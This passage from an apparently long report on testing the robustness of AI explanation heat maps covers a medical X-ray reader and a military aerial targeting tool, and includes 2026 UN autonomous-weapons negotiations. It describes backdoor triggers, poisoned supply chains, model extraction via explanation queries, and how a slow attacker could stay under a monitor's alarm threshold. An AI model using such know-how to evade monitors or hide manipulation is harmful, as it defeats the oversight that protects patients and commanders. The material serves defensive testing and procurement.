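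The draft's scope limits its effect on explanations even more than its wording does. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The aerial tool falls outside this definition because an analyst and a commander decide what to do with its output. A system that only produces target lists for people to approve would fall outside it too. Explanations are most useful when a person has to accept or reject a recommendation, and the draft largely excludes systems that work this way.

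### The 2026 outcome

The draft went through at least one more revision, in June 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, described measures to reduce risks at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Some form of the duty to understand therefore survived the negotiations, but Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

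At the same meeting, Russia maintained that existing law already applied fully to weapons with AI and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China welcomed the report, supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies within the convention, and called for a next mandate that all members could accept. Its statement was much shorter than Russia's and didn't mention explainability or reliability.

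China had been more specific in a 2022 working paper for the same talks. It described acceptable autonomous weapons as secure, reliable and always under human control, so that people could suspend them at any time. Its category of unacceptable weapons was very narrow, covering only weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature is close to unpredictability, but an unpredictable weapon would fall outside the category if somebody could switch it off.

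The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, at a conference that requires consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

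The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it should be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result a watered-down agreement, while the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference defended it as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

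The new mandate gives states a chance to restore the language on predictability, traceability and reliability. It is less likely to produce a rule that explanations must withstand attack, because no delegation in the January or September discussions described here asked for one. For the next two years at least, any such requirement for the aerial tool will probably have to come from the armed force that buys it.

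## What requirements could be written and tested?

A buyer who wants explanations that withstand attack will probably have to put this in the contract. "The tool shall provide robust explanations" isn't enough, because no test result could prove that a supplier had broken it. For the stability of the X-ray reader's heat maps, a requirement that the tool could fail might have these parts:

- **Recipient and purpose:** a radiologist uses the heat map to check where the tool found a pneumothorax.
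- **Threat model:** an attacker knows the whole system and can change every pixel of a stored scan by up to 8 brightness levels.
- **Property:** the heat map stays in place as long as the diagnosis stays the same.
- **Measure:** the share of the top 10% of image patches that are the same before and after the attack.
- **Threshold:** at least 70% in every trial.
- **Test:** an attack tuned to this tool, on 299 randomly chosen scans.
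- **Action on failure:** the hospital switches the heat maps off.

Published proposals supply some of these parts. To define an explanation's purpose, Sheh and Monteath suggest specifying its source, depth and scope. Depth is whether the explanation covers only how the model used this input, or also how the training data led the model to use it that way. Scope is whether it justifies one decision or teaches the user about the model more generally. A radiologist checking a scan needs a justification of one decision. An investigator asking why the aerial tool mistook a tractor for a tank also needs to know about the training data, which may show where else the tool will make the same mistake. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) criticises evaluations that assume all users need the same things from a heat map.

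The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns against comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans", which could refer to the best human or the average one. The TAID Working Group notes that loose metrics make a system less safe and overly strict ones make it inefficient, but its guidance contains no thresholds. The seven-part format and all the thresholds here are therefore illustrations, not published rules. A hospital could set its own thresholds by showing radiologists heat maps shifted by different amounts and finding how large a shift makes the radiologists start to look in the wrong place.

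### Testing without a correct heat map

Testers have no correct heat map to compare against, so they need another way to decide whether a tool has failed. The guidebook describes one called metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should either change the output in a known direction or leave it unchanged. The output should stay the same in a stability test, while in a faithfulness test the prediction should change when the tester removes whatever the explanation identified as important.

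*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test of whether an explanation is faithful. A language model decides whether some network traffic is an attack. In a second pass, it must justify that decision by quoting short pieces of the input word for word. The researchers then delete those pieces and run the classification again. The explanation passes if the decision changes or the model's support for it falls by at least a set amount. Another test keeps only the quoted pieces and checks whether they are enough to produce the same decision.

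For images, this test needs a control, because hiding part of a picture can disrupt a network whatever it contains. The tester should also hide random areas of the same size and shape, and count only the extra effect of hiding the highlighted areas.

### Requirements for both tools

The table applies the format to both tools. The recipients are the radiologist and the image analyst, who use a heat map to check one output at a time, and investigators, who use the log. A file's fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file.

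| Property | Threat | X-ray reader: test and threshold | If it fails | Aerial tool: test and threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The heat map misreports the model | Hide the top 10% of patches on 300 flagged scans. In 95% of them, the probability falls by at least 0.2 more than with random patches | Switch off the heat maps | The same test on 300 flagged vehicles in separate scenes | Switch off the heat maps |
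| Stability | Edited scans; painted or printed patterns on vehicles | Attack the heat maps of 299 scans digitally. At least 70% of the top patches stay the same in every scan | Switch off the heat maps | Photograph 59 vehicles with hostile patterns in separate field trials. The brightest patch stays on the vehicle every time | Give analysts a second photograph instead |
| Integrity of model and explanation software | An intruder or employee replaces a file | Compare fingerprints with an offline list at every start. No mismatch | Stop the tool | Compare fingerprints before every mission. No mismatch | Load a sealed copy; if that fails too, use the fallback |
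| Supply chain | A supplier passes on poisoned data or a backdoored model | The supplier lists the origin of all data, base models and software. An auditor traces a random 10% without finding an error | Don't install the tool | The armed force traces every item and does the final training itself | Replace the untraced item and retrain |
| Access to explanations | Somebody copies the model or extracts private data | A tester with an ordinary account can't get raw scores or other doctors' patients' heat maps | Close the interface | A tester with an ally's account can't get any heat map without approval, or any raw scores | Close the interface and assume the enemy has a copy |
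| User performance | Wrong advice comes with a convincing explanation | 30 radiologists keep at least 80% of their right answers when the advice is wrong | Remove the heat maps or change the training, then repeat | 30 analysts reach the same figure under operational time limits | Require a second analyst for every report |
| Logging | Somebody hides an attack | Investigators replay 100 random cases and get the same diagnosis and heat map every time | Suspend the tool | The same test at the home base, using logs from forward units | Stop using the tool for target reports |
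| Retesting after updates | An update weakens a protection | Repeat every test before release | Keep the old version | Repeat the digital tests before release, and the field and user trials every three months | Keep the old version, or release an urgent repair without heat maps |

The faithfulness tests are the same for both tools because no attacker is involved. The stability tests differ because an attacker in a hospital edits files, which testers can imitate cheaply, while an enemy attacking the aerial tool has to put something on a vehicle. Testing that takes real vehicles and flights, so the table lists fewer trials and a lower standard of evidence for the aerial tool.

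If a file has changed, a hospital can stop using the tool, but image analysts can't easily work without theirs, so they need a spare copy.

A hospital buys a finished product and has little power to demand the training data, so it relies on an auditor to check the supply chain. An armed force can insist on more access, but it faces a state that could have tampered with a base model years earlier. Doing the final training itself protects only that stage, because a backdoor in the base model may survive. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's information security agency, also treat documentation as part of protecting integrity. The Department of Defense recommends data cards, which record where the data came from, why and when it was collected, how developers processed it, and its known faults.

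Analysts take the user test under a time limit because they may have to work under one. Both groups should also see wrong advice with explanations designed to persuade. Fan and colleagues found such explanations most effective when people struggled to verify them.

Logs from forward units go to the home base because the enemy could capture a computer that held them. The retesting rules differ because a hospital can usually wait for an update, while an armed force may need to repair a model within hours of discovering an attack. Both need some retesting because, according to the guidebook, every retraining changes a model's performance, usually by an unpredictable amount.

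A single version of the tool has to pass all the tests, at a stated minimum accuracy. The guidebook describes a chemical alarm whose developers are rewarded only for detecting attacks. The alarm might then give so many false alarms that nobody can use it. Similarly, a contract that rewarded only stability could produce a heat map that never changes.

Perhaps no tool on sale would pass the stability test, since the training that protected heat maps in Noppel's experiments greatly reduced accuracy even on tiny photographs. A hospital that applied the table strictly might therefore end up with a tool without heat maps. That may be acceptable, since heat maps added only 1.5 percentage points to the ordinary model's benefit in the pneumonia trial.

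### Who may see an explanation

The access rules separate people who read explanations from people who examine the model. A radiologist needs a coloured overlay for the current patient, while an auditor needs the raw scores and the ability to run the model on altered inputs. If a supplier refuses this access for security reasons, the auditor could work in a secure room at the hospital and take away only the conclusions.

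A daily limit on queries can slow some attacks. The attack on census data described earlier used 1,000 counterfactual queries to copy a model, which would take 20 days under a limit of 50 a day. But copying the handwritten-digit model took only 10 gradient queries, so a daily limit can't replace a ban on returning raw gradients.

Keeping the model secret isn't enough either. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. It alters an image using the explanation of a second image, from the class the model ranked second. This disrupts the first image's explanation without significantly changing the prediction. Attackers could get the second image's explanation from an explanation service, so the armed force has a reason to approve each heat map before giving it to an ally.

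### What 299 trials can show

Suppose a tool fails on 1% of the scans it receives. The chance that it gets through n random, independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, and for 299 trials this is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

A tool with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than 5% of the time. If a tool does pass, the result supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 trials, the chance is still slightly above 5%. In general, the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below p is

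n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 59 trials for a rate below 5% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

A test that allows no failures can reject a good tool. A tool that fails on only 0.1% of scans, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. The contract could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which supports the same claim. It should also limit the number of attempts, because a tool with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with new scans each time.

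The trials must also be independent. If the 299 images come from ten flights over the same road, neighbouring frames are almost identical and the evidence may be closer to ten trials. Ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%. If 30 radiologists each read 20 scans, the 600 readings are not independent either, because one careless reader affects 20 of them.

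### Why an attacker needs a different test

The calculation assumes that the test scans resemble the ones the tool will receive, but an attacker can make sure they don't. Suppose one ordinary photograph in 10,000 shows a truck with the painted square that triggers the aerial tool's backdoor. A test on 299 random photographs would miss the backdoor about 97% of the time, and the enemy could then paint the square on every truck.

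The Department of Defense recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Standard test plans sample a range of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them, but this is often untrue of machine-learning models. A red team instead uses the result of each test to choose the next, so it searches the gaps between the sampled conditions. An adaptive red team also designs its attacks to defeat the specific defence in use.

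The two approaches work well together. Once the red team has found its best attack, testers can try it on 299 new random scans. If the attack never succeeds, they can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than 1% of such scans. This result doesn't cover attacks that the red team didn't think of.

One successful attack proves that the tool has a weakness, but a red team that finds none may simply have run out of time or ideas. A requirement for red-team testing should therefore state the team's resources, for example four people for 20 working days with full access to the model, the defence and the explanation software. The team's report should state how long the first successful attack took and how much it cost.

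### When no explanation is reliable

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the contract also needs requirements for resilience. The guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether the main model is dependable for each input. If it isn't, the monitor switches to a less capable but more dependable alternative. Warning signs include an input unlike the training data and an output that changes sharply when the input changes slightly.

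To check explanations, the monitor could draw two heat maps with unrelated methods, such as Grad-CAM and patch occlusion, and measure their overlap. Methods often disagree in ordinary use, so the hospital would have to set the alarm threshold using normal scans. If the alarm triggers on 2% of normal scans and the hospital processes 200 a day, there would be about four false alarms a day, so a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. Twelve or more in one day would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 days. An attacker who knows about the monitor may be able to fool both methods, so agreement doesn't prove that the heat maps are right.

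When the alarm triggers, the tool should hide both heat maps and display a message that no reliable explanation is available. Judging by the pneumonia trial, a small warning next to a heat map would probably have little effect. The tool should also withhold its diagnosis until the radiologist has read the scan unaided. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people can't reliably tell whether a strange explanation comes from a faulty explanation method or a faulty model.

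A hospital can fall back on its radiologists. The aerial unit might use a simple program that marks changes between two photographs of the same place. An older version of the same model would be a poor fallback if it also contains the backdoor.

The fallback needs its own tests. According to the guidebook, testers must check that the monitor detects problems in real time, that the system switches to the fallback and back promptly, and that the fallback performs adequately on the cases it receives. Those cases may be harder than average. If people take over, testers also have to consider their attention, fatigue and response time.

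Analyst capacity may be the biggest problem for the aerial unit. Suppose the tool screens 10,000 images a day, and ten analysts can each check 200. Without the tool, they can check only a fifth of the images. The unit needs to decide in advance which ones to check, perhaps those of the most important areas plus a random selection from everywhere else, so that the enemy can't predict which other areas will go unchecked.

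### One failure, from detection to recovery

Suppose an intruder breaks into the supplier's computers and alters the X-ray reader's explanation software so that heat maps for pneumothorax cover the shoulder. The supplier doesn't notice and sends it out as a signed update. The update draws normal heat maps until the following Monday, so it passes the hospital's tests.

1. **Detection, Monday 16:10.** The two explanation methods have disagreed on 12 scans since the morning, compared with about four on a normal day. The monitor has hidden the heat maps for all 12 and now alerts an engineer.
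2. **Fallback, 16:20.** The hospital switches the tool off. Radiologists read the remaining scans without it, urgent cases first.
3. **Preserving evidence, 16:45.** Engineers copy the model, the software and the logs before they change anything.
4. **Diagnosis, 19:00.** On an isolated computer, engineers run the day's 200 scans through the previous version. All 200 diagnoses match, but ten heat maps differ. The fingerprint of the model file is also correct, so the fault is in the explanation software.
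5. **Limiting harm, 20:00.** The log shows that the monitor hid eight of the ten altered heat maps. The other two reached radiologists, and one of them rejected a correct diagnosis. The hospital calls that patient back.
6. **Recovery, Tuesday 11:00.** Engineers restore the previous version from an offline copy, block the supplier's old signing key and repeat the automated tests. The tool goes back into service without heat maps until the supplier has explained the break-in.
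7. **Prevention.** The hospital warns other customers and starts testing updates with the computer's clock set forward.

A more patient attacker might escape the daily alarm. If the software altered only three heat maps a day and the monitor caught 80% of them, the average would rise from four alarms a day to about 6.4, which could easily happen by chance. But over a week there would be about 45 alarms instead of 28, and fewer than one ordinary week in 500 would have that many. The hospital should therefore count alarms over periods of different lengths.

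Recovery also depended on having a clean older version and a log that the intruder couldn't edit. With the aerial tool, the first step after detection would probably be to warn commanders who had received affected reports, because they might act on those reports before engineers found the fault.

The hospital could, for example, require staff to switch the tool off within 15 minutes of an alarm, identify every affected scan within 24 hours and restore a tested version within 48 hours. It could test this by running unannounced drills with altered software.

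### Putting the evidence together

Somebody still has to decide whether these results justify using the tool. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a version for US defence in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Its main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in use, provided it operates within its defined scope. Developers then divide this into smaller claims.

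For the aerial tool, part of the case might look like this. The last column is an addition to the framework to make reviewers look for weaknesses.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The heat map shows what the model used | The test that hides highlighted patches | The model has learned to recognise hidden patches |
| Enemy patterns don't move the heat map off the vehicle | 59 field trials and a red-team report | The enemy has more time than the red team had |
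| Analysts reject wrong detections | The user trial | The trial was easier than real work |
| The unit can detect a failure and keep working | Unannounced drills | A real attack is too slow to trigger the alarm |

The framework has three phases. Developers first describe the system, define the claims and plan what evidence they need. They then test the system, fix problems and test it again until the people responsible accept the case. Because an accepted case can become invalid, they then monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

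The main advantage of an assurance case is that it connects evaluations that different teams usually do separately. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot whose security testers look for ordinary software vulnerabilities and whose safety board checks the mechanical parts, but neither considers whether a hostile input could make the robot move dangerously. The same gap could easily arise if one team tested whether analysts understood the heat maps and another tested attacks on the detections. A claim that analysts can use the heat maps while the system is under attack would need evidence from both teams.

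But the framework deliberately sets no thresholds for individual systems and doesn't prescribe test methods or roles. A supplier could make its case look sound by using tests that are too easy, so an independent reviewer should examine the thresholds as well as the results.

Sources also disagree to some extent about using explanations as evidence. The Department of Defense argues that they can help show that a model gets the right answers for the right reasons and wasn't merely lucky on a small number of test cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), from the German security agency BSI, questions whether post-hoc explanations are secure and reliable enough for assessing AI products. This concern is hard to answer when the supplier provides the explanations. Testers who compute their own don't have to rely on the supplier's, but the supplier could still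 have trained the model to fool their method, as Heo and colleagues did. It seems safest to use explanations to find possible faults, then confirm those faults by changing the input.

### Tools for testing

The Pentagon's main set of tools comes from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme funded from fiscal year 2023 to fiscal year 2029. Checkmaite, software that began as a way to combine JATIC's tools, covers image classifiers and object detectors. It therefore suits both tools here, but not a language model that writes rationales.

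Checkmaite's *Using JATIC tools* lists DataEval, which looks for biased, faulty or outdated data; the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which simulates realistic changes in images; and XAITK-Saliency, which draws heat maps by hiding parts of an image. JATIC's HEART library adds attacks on the model, with and without access to its internals, and accounts for whether an attack would be physically possible. HEART builds on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), credits that toolbox to IBM.

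None of the tools in these lists attacks explanations. A tester could alter an image with HEART and compare the heat maps from before and after, but an attack that aims to change a detection is a weak test of whether somebody could move the heat map on purpose. Testers would have to write an attack on the heat map themselves.

Testing heat maps against attacks could also take a lot of computing. Checkmaite's *XAITK Tutorial* says that a reasonable heat map may need 1,000 or more runs of the model, and recommends the tool only for a small selection of images. Comparing heat maps before and after an attack on 299 images would take about 600,000 runs, or less than two hours at 100 runs a second. An attack that improved its image over 500 steps, and needed a new heat map at each step, would take about 150 million runs, or 17 days. Attacks that use the model's gradients need much less computing,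 but they require access to the model's internals. XAITK-Saliency favours methods that treat the model as a black box because testers may not have that access, which is another reason to secure it in the contract.

The settings can change the result too. With only 200 partly hidden versions of an image, the tutorial's heat map for a person was noisier and less precise than with 1,000. Small objects need more versions, which matters for vehicles seen from the air. The colour used to hide parts of the image can also confuse a detector, and running several calculations at once can slightly change the heat map. A requirement should therefore specify all these settings, or a supplier could keep trying new ones until the tool passed. People generally have to interpret the heat maps, so the pass decision can't be fully automated.

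### Cost and risk

This testing is expensive. A red team of four working for 20 days uses 80 person-days. A one-day trial with 30 radiologists uses another 30, and the radiologists don't see patients that day. Large suppliers can spread the cost over many customers, but small ones may leave the market. In an armed force, a long test can also delay a tool that soldiers need.

Requirements can depend on risk. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA proposes to classify AI systems by how much authority they have, and to base the required assurance on both that authority and the system's effect on safety. A hospital could do something similar. If it uses the X-ray reader only to audit old scans, file checks and logs may be enough. If the tool decides which scans radiologists read first, the hospital should add the digital tests. If a heat map is the reason for skipping a second reading,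 the full set seems justified.

A tool's formal authority can be a misleading guide to its risk. The aerial tool only gives advice, but analysts who have time to view only a fifth of the images may never look at one it hasn't flagged. The buyer should also consider how often people reject the tool's advice, how much time they have and whether anyone else checks the result.

Buyers can save money on testing by removing explanations that nobody uses. Removing a heat map, for example, removes the need to test its stability. Hospitals that use the same version of a tool can also share one red-team report. Armed forces will find sharing harder, because a report on how to defeat the aerial tool would be very useful to an enemy.
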